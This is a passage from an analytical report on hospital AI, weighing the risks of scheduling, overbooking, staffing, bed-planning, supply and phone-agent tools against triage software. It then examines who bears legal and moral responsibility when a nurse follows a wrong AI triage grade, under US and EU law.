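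Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had checked all or most. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%, and another 21% didn't know whether anyone had checked. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those asked replied. The figures also don't show whether scheduling software gets as much scrutiny as clinical software.

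Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025) reports lower figures from an earlier study, which found that 61% of hospitals with such models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study used the 2023 round of the same survey, for which Chang and colleagues reported 80% and 73%. The lower figures apparently leave out hospitals that checked only some of their models.

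The hospitals still deciding where to start with AI are mainly smaller ones. In 2024, 96% of the largest hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to check their models. They have the most reason to start cautiously, but they may be the least able to tell whether an administrative tool is working.

### Appointment scheduling

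Scheduling software often predicts the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes one such model, trained on records from a rural health system in Wisconsin. Patients aged 21 to 30 missed 11.8% of their appointments, while those over 60 missed 2.9%. A clinic can act on the prediction by phoning the patient beforehand or booking a second patient into the same slot.

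#### Reminder calls

Phone calls from staff have reduced missed visits in some trials. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, describes one by Shah and colleagues in which high-risk patients missed 22.8% of visits when staff phoned them and 29.2% when staff didn't. In another, by Tarabichi and colleagues, calls reduced missed visits from 36% to 33% overall and from 42% to 36% among Black patients, which narrowed the racial gap.

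A Swiss test was less successful. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, trained a model on 38,141 MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. In 2023, staff phoned 274 patients whom the model rated as high-risk and did not phone 460 others. The two groups missed 21.9% and 22.0% of their appointments, respectively. Staff reached only 158 of the 274. Those patients missed fewer appointments than the ones who didn't answer, but people who answer the phone may be more likely to keep appointments anyway. The test was also so small that it could have failed to detect a true reduction of about six percentage points, close to the one Shah and colleagues found.

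The model had also become less accurate by then. Its AUC fell from 0.65 on past records to 0.61 on new appointments, partly because the hospital's work had changed. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments to nearly 10%. Staff also left the field for the scan's reason blank less often, and a blank there had been one of the strongest signs that a patient would not come. A triage model can go out of date in the same way.

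A hospital may not need a model to get these benefits. Flagel's review describes a trial at 14 Israeli hospitals that varied only the wording of text reminders. Patients missed 14.2% of appointments with the best message and 21.1% with the standard one. No study in the review compared calls to patients chosen by a model with calls to patients chosen without one.

Errors do very little harm when a model predicts which patients need a call about their appointment. A patient who was going to come anyway gets an unnecessary call. Missing an appointment can be dangerous, but a patient the model overlooks is no worse off than they would be without it.

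#### Overbooking

Overbooking uses the same prediction in a riskier way. If a clinic books two patients for 9:00 and each has a 40% chance of not coming, both will turn up 36% of the time. If each has a 10% chance of not coming, both will turn up 81% of the time. Software set to keep waiting and idle time low will therefore put patients who are predicted to be more likely to miss appointments into the shared slots. When a patient in the first pair arrives on time, there is a 60% chance that the other patient will be there too.

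In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of this at a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than others. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling systems made the Black patients in their data wait about 30% longer. The software could produce this result while working exactly as designed, because it minimized the total cost of waiting and idle time without regard to who did the waiting.

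The researchers then changed the software's goal to minimising the wait for whichever racial group it predicted would wait longest. This eliminated the gap and kept the clinic's costs about the same. Methods that ignored race couldn't do both.

The benefit of overbooking is uncertain too. Flagel cites a review that found three studies of overbooking and very low certainty that it had any effect. He also describes a US health system that used its no-show model for reminders but rejected overbooking as unfair.

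The harm is mostly an hour lost in a waiting room, although some patients may give up and leave. Staff can see at once when two people arrive for one slot, but they would see the racial gap in waiting times only if someone compared the averages by group, so it can go unnoticed for years.

### Nurse staffing

Staffing software predicts how many patients a ward will have and how much nursing they will need, then recommends or sets the number of nurses on each shift. Some systems also choose which nurses work.

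A wrong forecast can lead to deaths if it leaves nurses with too many patients. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken et al., 2014) covered surgical patients at 300 hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days of admission. If 2% of patients would otherwise die, that is about 1.4 more deaths per 1,000. Suppose a hospital system treats 100,000 patients, and staffing software leaves the nurses of 10,000 of them with one patient too many. If the association is causal, about 14 more people die. That is a similar scale of harm to the invented example, in which triage software seriously harmed 30 of 100,000 patients.

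The comparison is crude, because Aiken and colleagues compared hospitals' average workloads, not single shifts, and better-staffed hospitals may be better in other ways. A charge nurse may also catch a bad forecast before the shift begins. But the comparison is enough to show that scheduling nurses and ordering gloves don't belong in the same risk category.

Noticing a wrong forecast only helps if someone can change the rota. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, who has asked not to work a particular night. She spends the week looking for someone on the staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody and turns up for the shift. Susan is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story can't show how often this happens, but a hospital can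 check before buying a scheduling system whether its staff will be able to override it.

Wells and Park also write that little is known about whether AI tools save health care providers money. They found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors.

Some facilities now fill empty shifts through apps that work like ride-hailing services. In Tech Policy Press' *AI gig work and the future of nursing*, Wells describes apps that mostly take on nurses without an interview and match them to shifts by algorithm. A full rota can therefore include someone who has never worked on that ward and doesn't know where the emergency equipment is, and software that only counts nurses would mark the shift as properly staffed.

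Nurses notice a short-staffed shift as soon as it starts, but by then it may be too late to find more staff. The harm from the shortage is much harder to trace. If a patient deteriorates at 3 a.m. and nobody checks on them until 4, reviewers will probably look at what the nurse did and may never examine the forecast that left her with too many patients.

### Bed planning

The Mount Sinai model that Nover and colleagues compared with triage nurses is a kind of bed-planning tool, because it predicts who will be admitted. With an early prediction, the hospital can start preparing a bed while the patient is still having tests.

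The model's predictions about individual patients are often wrong. The accuracy figures in that study imply that it would have flagged about 10,600 of the 46,912 visits for admission, and that about 4,200 of those patients went home. Bed planning can tolerate these errors better than triage can, because they partly cancel out in the total. If 20 patients each have a 30% chance of admission, the hospital will need about six beds, whichever patients turn out to need them. In triage, grading one patient too high doesn't help another who was graded too low.

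Forecasting errors add up when they all go in the same direction. A model trained before a bad flu season may underestimate admissions every night for weeks. Suppose the forecast is eight beds short each night, and eight patients wait in the emergency department until morning. At Jones and colleagues' estimate of one extra death per 82 delayed patients, that would mean about one extra death every ten nights, if the delays cause those deaths. Forecasting too many admissions is less dangerous, though the hospital may postpone operations to keep beds free.

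Staff discover a bed shortage within hours, because patients are lying in the corridor. They can sometimes correct it by opening more beds, if there are enough nurses to staff them. The Mount Sinai study didn't test whether its predictions got patients to a ward sooner, so that benefit is still unproven.

Planning the number of beds is also different from deciding who gets the next one. Software that ranks waiting patients for a bed is sorting them by need, whatever the product is called. Software that suggests which inpatients could go home today does the same.

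### Supplies

Supply software predicts how much of each item a hospital will use and recommends or decides what to order. It comes closest to being as safe as the advice assumes, largely because items already in the stockroom can cover a shortfall if the software predicts too little use.

Suppose a hospital uses 100 bags of fluid a day and the software mistakenly orders 80. With 500 bags in reserve, staff have 25 days to notice the falling stock before they run out. With 40 bags, they have two. A hospital may buy the software precisely because it promises to reduce the money tied up in stock, and if it succeeds, it uses up the reserve that made its mistakes harmless. (The numbers are invented.)

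In the autumn of 2024, a hurricane closed a factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of US intravenous fluids, and hospitals postponed operations to save what they had. A faulty ordering model that many hospitals share could also cause a widespread shortage, though a smaller one.

The harm from a shortage also depends on the item. Running out of one brand of glove is a nuisance, but running out of a rare antidote or a blood type can kill someone that night. A sensible first project would let the software order common items that have substitutes, set a minimum stock level that the software can't lower, and leave all other orders to a pharmacist or a purchasing clerk.

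### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

The best-known example of an administrative measure that harmed patients predates the current tools. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., *Science*, 2019) examined software that helped select patients for programmes offering extra care, such as more time with nurses. To identify the sickest patients, the developers used the predicted cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

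Cost was a poor measure of illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. At the score where patients automatically qualified for consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

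A check for accuracy could have missed this bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and its developers had designed it to predict costs. The 82% of hospitals that check their models' accuracy might therefore pass a similar model. To find the bias, they would need to compare the model's scores with a direct measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. When the researchers worked with the developer to include health in what the algorithm predicted, the bias fell by 84%.

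The danger arose when cost data suitable for budgeting was used to rank patients by how sick they were, which nobody had intended. The same could happen with a no-show score. Flagel proposes feeding such scores into clinical risk models, arguing that people who miss appointments are at greater risk. That could alert a nurse to a pregnant woman who has stopped attending her check-ups, but it would also let any error in the scheduling model affect her care.

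### Duke's phone agent

Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent, Sage, falls between administration and triage. It collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot. Sage is projected to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

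This looks like a good administrative use. A nurse who isn't rearranging appointments can call back sooner about a dangerous side effect. But callers don't always know whether their call is administrative or clinical. Suppose a patient on chemotherapy calls to move an appointment and mentions that she has felt a bit warm since last night. Yesil points out that even a low fever can signal a life-threatening infection in such a patient, and the Emergency Severity Index handbook lists fever during chemotherapy as a reason for level 2. If the agent treats this as a scheduling call, it has in effect triaged her as able to wait.

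About 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go straight to a nurse. If the agent missed an urgent symptom in 1% of those, about five patients per 1,000 calls would be at risk. The 1% is invented, and some of these callers may still reach a nurse after the agent has taken their details. Hospitals can't work out the true figure from the fall in calls or the hours saved. Yesil argues that they should measure whether the agent passes on the right patients and what happens to those patients afterwards.

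Elsewhere at Duke, nurses do this sorting themselves. DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, describes a team of nurses in the endocrinology division who read all incoming patient messages, answer some and forward the rest. Many of the messages are administrative, and the work has become a substantial burden for the team, but it means that a nurse decides whether each message is clinical.

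The cancer institute also uses AI to schedule newly diagnosed patients. According to DIHI, the software reviews a patient's chart and determines the appropriate provider and time window for the appointment. This is scheduling, but it also involves deciding how soon someone needs to be seen, as a triage nurse does, though over weeks instead of minutes. A window two weeks too late could let a fast-growing cancer spread.

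A product can also move from administrative to clinical work after a hospital has bought it. In April 2026, Ellipsis Health announced a partnership that would extend its agent, Sage, from routine outreach to "real-time symptom assessment". A hospital that approved Sage for answering phones would need to review it again before using it to assess symptoms.

As a simple precaution, the agent could ask every caller on chemotherapy about fever, whatever they rang about, and pass any mention of a symptom to a nurse. Nurses could also listen to a random sample of the calls the agent classed as routine. Otherwise, the hospital would hear only about mistakes that patients or their families reported.

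### What makes a use low-stakes

Four features affect a tool's safety more than whether it counts as administrative. A tool is safer when staff have time or spare stock to draw on before an error does harm, when errors are visible, when staff can still undo an error once they find it, and when several human decisions stand between the software's output and the patient.

| Use | Slack | Can staff undo an error? | Would they notice it? |
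|---|---|---|---|
| Supply orders with a good reserve | Days or weeks | Usually | Yes, by counting stock |
| Reminder calls | Days | Little to undo | Yes, when patients don't come |
| Overbooking | None once both patients arrive | Not that day | The queue, but not who waits longest |
| Bed planning | Hours | If nurses are available | Within hours |
| Nurse staffing | Hours | Rarely during the shift | The shortage, but often not the harm |
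| Phone agent | Minutes to days | If the patient calls back | Often not |
| Triage grade | Minutes to hours | If a nurse reassesses in time | Often not |

Distance from the patient is the least reliable of the four. It gives other people a chance to step in, but it also makes harm harder to trace. A family may eventually learn that triage software graded their father as level 4, but they are much less likely to learn that scheduling software left his ward a nurse short.

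A hospital can change most of these features without changing the software. A no-show model is nearly harmless when staff use it to decide which patients to phone, but riskier when they use it to book two patients into one slot. Staffing software becomes safer if the charge nurse can overrule it and has extra staff to call in. Triage software can gain some of the same protection if it can only raise the urgency a nurse has assigned, never lower it. By these criteria, it could then be a safer first project than software that sets a rota nobody on the ward can change.

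## Who is responsible when a clinician relied on the tool

Suppose a 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with back pain and shivering. Her temperature is 37.9°C, her heart rate is 104 and she takes 22 breaths a minute. The triage software recommends level 4. The nurse has nine more people waiting and accepts the recommendation. The woman has early sepsis from a kidney infection, and four hours later she dies in the waiting room.

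The patient's family could sue the nurse, the hospital or the software's maker, and each could blame another. The nurse relied on a tool the hospital had told him to use, and the hospital relied on the maker's tests, but the maker's contract left the final decision to the clinician.

### What the family has to prove

Medical injury claims usually allege negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury, as Mello explains in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides for nurses.

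A triage nurse clearly owes the patient a duty of care. Whether he breached it depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. American courts traditionally judged this by what clinicians customarily do. Mello notes that the 2024 *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law, instead bases the standard on what the profession regards as competent, so following common practice is no excuse if that practice falls short. If most nurses in crowded departments accept the software's grade without checking it, a nurse who does the same might avoid liability under the older test but not under the newer one.

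*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces the English test for medical negligence to two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors aren't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis.

A breach looks likely here. The woman's heart and breathing rates are both above the limits at which the Emergency Severity Index handbook tells nurses to reconsider the grade. A nurse who suspected a serious infection would also expect her to need blood tests and intravenous antibiotics, which count as two resources and would put her in level 3 or higher. He could also see her shivering. Kusterbeck, writing about emergency department malpractice, quotes a warning about a very similar case, in which software clears a patient with early sepsis and borderline vital signs to go home,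 while an experienced clinician senses that something is wrong.

Causation is harder to prove, because some patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment. Suppose 15% of patients like this woman die if they get treatment at once, and 25% die after a four-hour delay (invented figures). The chance that the delay caused a particular death is:

(25 − 15) ÷ 25 = 40%

Courts generally require the family to show that the breach more likely than not caused the death. If the probability that it did is only 40%, the claim fails, even though the delay kills ten in every hundred such patients. To win on statistics alone, the family would have to show that the delay more than doubled the risk of death. Some US states soften this rule by allowing compensation for a lost chance of survival.

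### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies the standard of care to clinicians who receive advice from AI. Its grid covers every combination of answers to three questions: whether the AI recommends usual care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the clinician follows it.

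| AI recommends | Advice is | Clinician | Patient | Clinician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Usual care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes |
| Usual care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No |
| Usual care | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | No |
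| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight combinations, and the clinician is liable in the two where the patient received unusual care, regardless of what the AI advised. A clinician who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore give usual care whatever the software recommends. As MedTech Dive reported at the time, this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, which wastes its advice when its recommendation is better than theirs.

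In the woman's case, level 4 departed from usual care, and the nurse followed wrong advice, so he is probably liable. If all her vital signs had been normal and she had looked well, a competent nurse might also have chosen level 4. She would still have died, but her nurse would probably not be liable.

The grid fits triage imperfectly because it assumes either choice can injure the patient. Moving a patient up the queue rarely injures that patient. It may injure someone further back, but that person's family would struggle to find out whose grade caused the wait. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives nurses a reason to reject the software when it recommends a less urgent grade and accept it when it recommends a more urgent one, which leads to over-triage.

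#### If following the software becomes usual care

Two results in the grid could change as AI becomes common. A clinician who followed wrong advice could say that any competent colleague would have followed it too, and one who rejected good advice could become liable for the harm. The first change will probably come sooner, because courts have long protected clinicians who follow an older practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts. Ignoring AI is therefore likely to remain defensible for some time.

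Sara Gerke, one of the grid's creators, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI isn't yet part of the standard of care but may be soon. She wants medical societies to give clinicians guidance, and thinks the safest way for clinicians to use AI for now is to confirm their own judgement.

Some legal scholars expect the standard to change once AI is demonstrably better than doctors, but Berz disagrees. A tool that outperforms the average clinician may not outperform the one in court, and it can improve average results while doing worse for people with rare conditions or from groups that its training data barely covers. She thinks clinicians should have to justify rejecting the software's advice only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the clinician can see in medical terms why it gave that advice.

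Her second condition would settle most triage disputes today, because professional bodies have endorsed AI support in general terms but haven't told nurses to follow a particular product. But her point about individual clinicians is weaker in a hospital that audits its nurses. If the records show that a nurse is less accurate than the software on patients of this kind, he can't rely on the possibility that he is better than average.

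Endorsement wouldn't fully protect the nurse either. Berz argues that following an endorsed tool is reasonable on the face of it, but becomes negligent if the clinician ignores the tool's known limits or clear signs that it is wrong. She also considers it riskier to rely on software meant to speed up work than on software meant to improve diagnosis, but triage software is often promoted as doing both.

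### What mock jurors decide

In an American trial, jurors decide whether the clinician acted reasonably, so legal doctrine doesn't fully determine the result. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested how jurors might decide in an online experiment with about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one version of a story in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

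Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting an AI recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care gave doctors no similar protection. Participants therefore judged doctors who followed unusual advice that turned out to be wrong less harshly than the grid implies. The researchers concluded that the prospect of lawsuits was unlikely to discourage the use of AI and might encourage it.

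Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI about a scan. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case.

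Brown University (2025) reports that only half of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the brain bleed. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Knowing the error rate seems to have made them more forgiving of the radiologist's mistake.

The woman's nurse is in a similar position to a radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. If jurors treated him the same way, his agreement with the software would help his defense, and the maker's published error rate would help it further. A nurse who entered level 4 after the software recommended level 2 would be much more likely to be found liable. These results would give nurses another reason to accept any urgent recommendation, including false alarms.

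How the clinician uses the software also matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nurses who enter their own triage grade before seeing the software's might gain similar protection, whether or not doing so makes them more accurate.

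Jurors may also blame the nearest clinician too much. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that people see the clinician as controlling the technology, so responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator".

None of these experiments involved nurses or triage. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and most claims settle before a verdict. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people assign blame than of how often a hospital would lose.

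### The hospital

The nurse is unlikely to pay the family himself. Employers are liable for negligence by employees in the course of their work, and most nurses are hospital employees. If the nurse was negligent, the family can claim from the hospital without showing that the hospital itself did anything wrong. The hospital's liability is less straightforward for emergency doctors, many of whom are contractors in the United States. A nursing board could still investigate the nurse, and he could lose his licence even if the hospital pays all the damages.

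A hospital also has its own duty to take reasonable care in choosing staff, and a court could apply similar reasoning to software. It could consider whether the hospital asked if the maker had tested the tool on similar patients, and whether the hospital checked the results after installation. American courts have not settled how much a hospital must investigate the products it buys, and they are unlikely to require it to supervise every recommendation as it appears. But a hospital that never measured how many critically ill patients its software put in level 4 would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care.

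Mello's slides describe an invented case in which the hospital's decisions matter more than the nurse's. Nurses once screened every patient for sepsis at the start of each shift. The hospital then adopted software that checks patients' records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. The software predicts sepsis more accurately than the old method. But one patient, Mr Park, has unusual vital signs because of earlier illness and recent surgery, so the software doesn't alert the nurse, and he dies.

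If the hospital told nurses to rely on the software, it removed a check that might have saved Mr Park, but if it told them to keep screening, the nurse is more exposed to liability. Mello asks what the hospital told staff about the tool's performance, because a nurse can hardly watch for a weakness nobody has mentioned. In the woman's case, the hospital may also have chosen the cut-off that put her in level 4, set the grade as a default and left one nurse to handle ten patients. Automation bias is well known, so a hospital can't easily claim to be surprised when a hurried nurse accepts a wrong grade.

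#### Records

The patient's family needs to know what the software recommended, what information it used and why the nurse accepted its triage grade. Mello advises hospitals to record the software's inputs, outputs and version, along with the clinician's reasons, and these records can help either side in a dispute.

Destroying AI records, or never creating them, may not help the hospital. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to take required noise measurements and the court then viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. She argues that judges could treat missing AI records the same way if the hospital had a duty to keep them. The EU's AI Act will strengthen that argument once its duties for high-risk systems apply, because hospitals will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

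### The maker

A family that sues the maker can claim that the maker was negligent or that it sold a defective product. Under strict product liability, the family has to show only that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. This helps a family that can't find out how the company developed the tool. But American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product.

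Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) summarizes their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which they reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. Few of the decisions were about AI itself, but patients repeatedly faced the same obstacles. They had to identify the flaw in the software's design, not just show that it gave a wrong answer, and most states also require evidence that a safer design was feasible.

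The woman's family would therefore have to explain why the model rated her as low-risk. Even then, the maker could argue that the model made no difference, because an unaided nurse would also have chosen level 4. This argument is plausible, since the large Californian study found that unaided nurses often make that mistake. Federal approval can also block some claims under state law, although most AI devices have come to market by a route that doesn't give makers this protection.

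The maker's other main defence is that a clinician stood between the software and the patient. Drug companies have long used a version of this defence, under which they must warn the doctor about a drug's dangers and the doctor decides whether to prescribe it. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama case from 2023, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the negligence claim against the developer. The developer's licence left final decisions to physicians, and state law didn't class the company as a health care provider.

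But makers don't always escape liability. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen in a drug-ordering system had made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. Blaming the clinician is also a much weaker defence in autonomous triage, because no clinician makes the decision. The defence is also harder to argue if the company has advertised its software as better than nurses.

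Hospitals that start by using AI for administrative work can still be sued over it, and such suits may be easier to bring than malpractice claims. Mello and Guha cite *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software handled administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice.

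#### Contracts

A contract can change who ultimately pays. In an indemnification clause, one side promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If the maker indemnifies the hospital for wrong outputs, the hospital can pay the woman's family and recover the money from the maker. If the hospital indemnifies the maker instead, it covers the maker's losses as well as its own. The clause doesn't bind the family, because they didn't sign it.

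Mello and Guha argue that hospitals have bargaining power because many developers compete for their business. They suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor installation or misuse. That would leave the nurse's case in dispute, because the model produced the wrong grade and the nurse accepted it. A small rural hospital also has less bargaining power than a large hospital system.

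A June opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians' writing, criticizes vendors for still putting all the risk of their models' mistakes on clinicians. Its author accepts that disclaimers "worked when software just scheduled appointments", but rejects them for software that assesses suicide risk.

### What is changing in the United States

In October 2026, Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him as saying that health care providers remain liable in most states. Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance, which suggests that it expects to bear some of the risk.

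Other insurers are more cautious. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. General liability policies are separate from malpractice cover, but a hospital should check both before assuming it is insured against a language model's mistakes.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. Under the AMA's proposals, developers would have to carry insurance and disclose how their products perform, and a hospital or insurer that requires clinicians to use a product would answer for the harm caused by the product's errors. The article gives triage errors as an example, because software could misjudge how ill a patient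 is without the doctor knowing. The proposals concern physicians, so they wouldn't automatically protect a nurse who accepted the software's grade.

The AMA also objects to contracts that shift the cost away from vendors, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA represents the physicians the new laws would protect, which is a reason to examine its case carefully, but not to reject it.

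Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else was at fault. The maker of triage software could, for example, argue that the nurse who used it was at fault.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

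The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, a question that is disputed in the United States. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Software that hospitals already use will generally stay under the older rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

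Several of its provisions would help the woman's family. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the software was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family if a defect also contributed to the death. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to them.

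The family still has to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed case of sepsis doesn't prove this, because every triage tool misses some patients. A court might compare the tool with nurses or with rival software, or ask whether the maker warned hospitals about patients like the woman. In many countries, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A hospital that substantially modifies the software on its own may take on the maker's liability.

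A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with negligence by making it easier to obtain evidence and to link someone's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Its withdrawal matters less for decision support than for autonomous triage because, as Berz notes, the Commission assumed that cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice raised no special difficulty. Berz rejects that assumption because clinicians often can't check how the software reached its answer.

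### Who deserves the blame

A court can decide who pays damages without deciding who deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. If a machine changes its own rules by learning, its makers and users may no longer be able to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

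The argument only partly fits the woman's case. The maker couldn't predict that its model would misgrade her, but it could predict that some patients would be misgraded, and the hospital accepted that risk when it chose the cut-off. People can be responsible for exposing patients to a known error rate without foreseeing each death. Many triage models also stop learning before hospitals install them. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea of a gap more generally, arguing that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

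Blaming the wrong person may be a greater danger than a gap in responsibility. M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they had barely been flying by hand.

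Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). They worry that AI reduces clinicians to checking its recommendations while leaving them legally accountable for decisions they don't properly control or understand. A clinician who makes such a decision may also suffer badly if the patient dies. They want hospitals to consider using AI in other ways that give clinicians a larger part in the decision.

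The nurse had some control, however, because he could read the monitor, see the patient and change the grade. How much blame he deserves depends on what he knew and how much time he had. If he ignored a colleague who told him that the woman looked very ill, the workload is a poor excuse. If the hospital gave him 20 seconds per patient and had told him the software was nearly always right, most of the blame belongs with the people who arranged the work. He may feel terrible in either case, but that isn't evidence of guilt.

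#### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes accept a gap in responsibility. In a tragic choice, every option violates some serious moral demand. People may pretend that the choice wasn't tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or leave it to someone else, who then bears the burden. Delegating the choice to a machine could do less harm, because the machine doesn't suffer, but only if we don't then look for a human to blame.

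If two patients in triage are equally likely to die without the last intensive care bed, a nurse may lose sleep over whichever decision he makes. Letting software choose might spare him that without making the result worse.

The woman's death was different because nobody had to sacrifice her for another patient. A correct grade would have moved her ahead of people who could safely wait, so Danaher's argument gives little reason to excuse anyone for her death. Even in a truly tragic case, someone has to decide what the software should favour, such as the patient's chance of survival or the years they might gain. Delegation moves that choice from the nurse on duty to a committee that made it months earlier and can answer for it.

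Making such choices painless for nurses also has drawbacks. Hospitals face some of these choices because they have too few beds, and a nurse's distress can help persuade managers to open more. Families may also want a person to explain what happened. A hospital can address both concerns without making one nurse responsible for the decision, by publishing how often it runs out of beds and explaining the decision to the family.

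### Who should pay

The proposals to change the law differ mainly in what the family would have to prove and how much incentive each party would have to prevent another death.

#### Sharing the liability

A court could divide the cost between the nurse's employer and the maker according to how much each contributed. Berz cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to divide responsibility among all the companies that build and adapt an AI system, according to their technical influence and control. *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) discusses treating everyone involved as a common enterprise, so that the patient doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault.

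If the family must prove each party's share of the responsibility, they need experts on both nursing and software, and could spend years in court. If they can instead collect the full amount from the hospital, which then recovers the maker's share, the hospital and the maker argue over the split between themselves, and they are the ones with the evidence.

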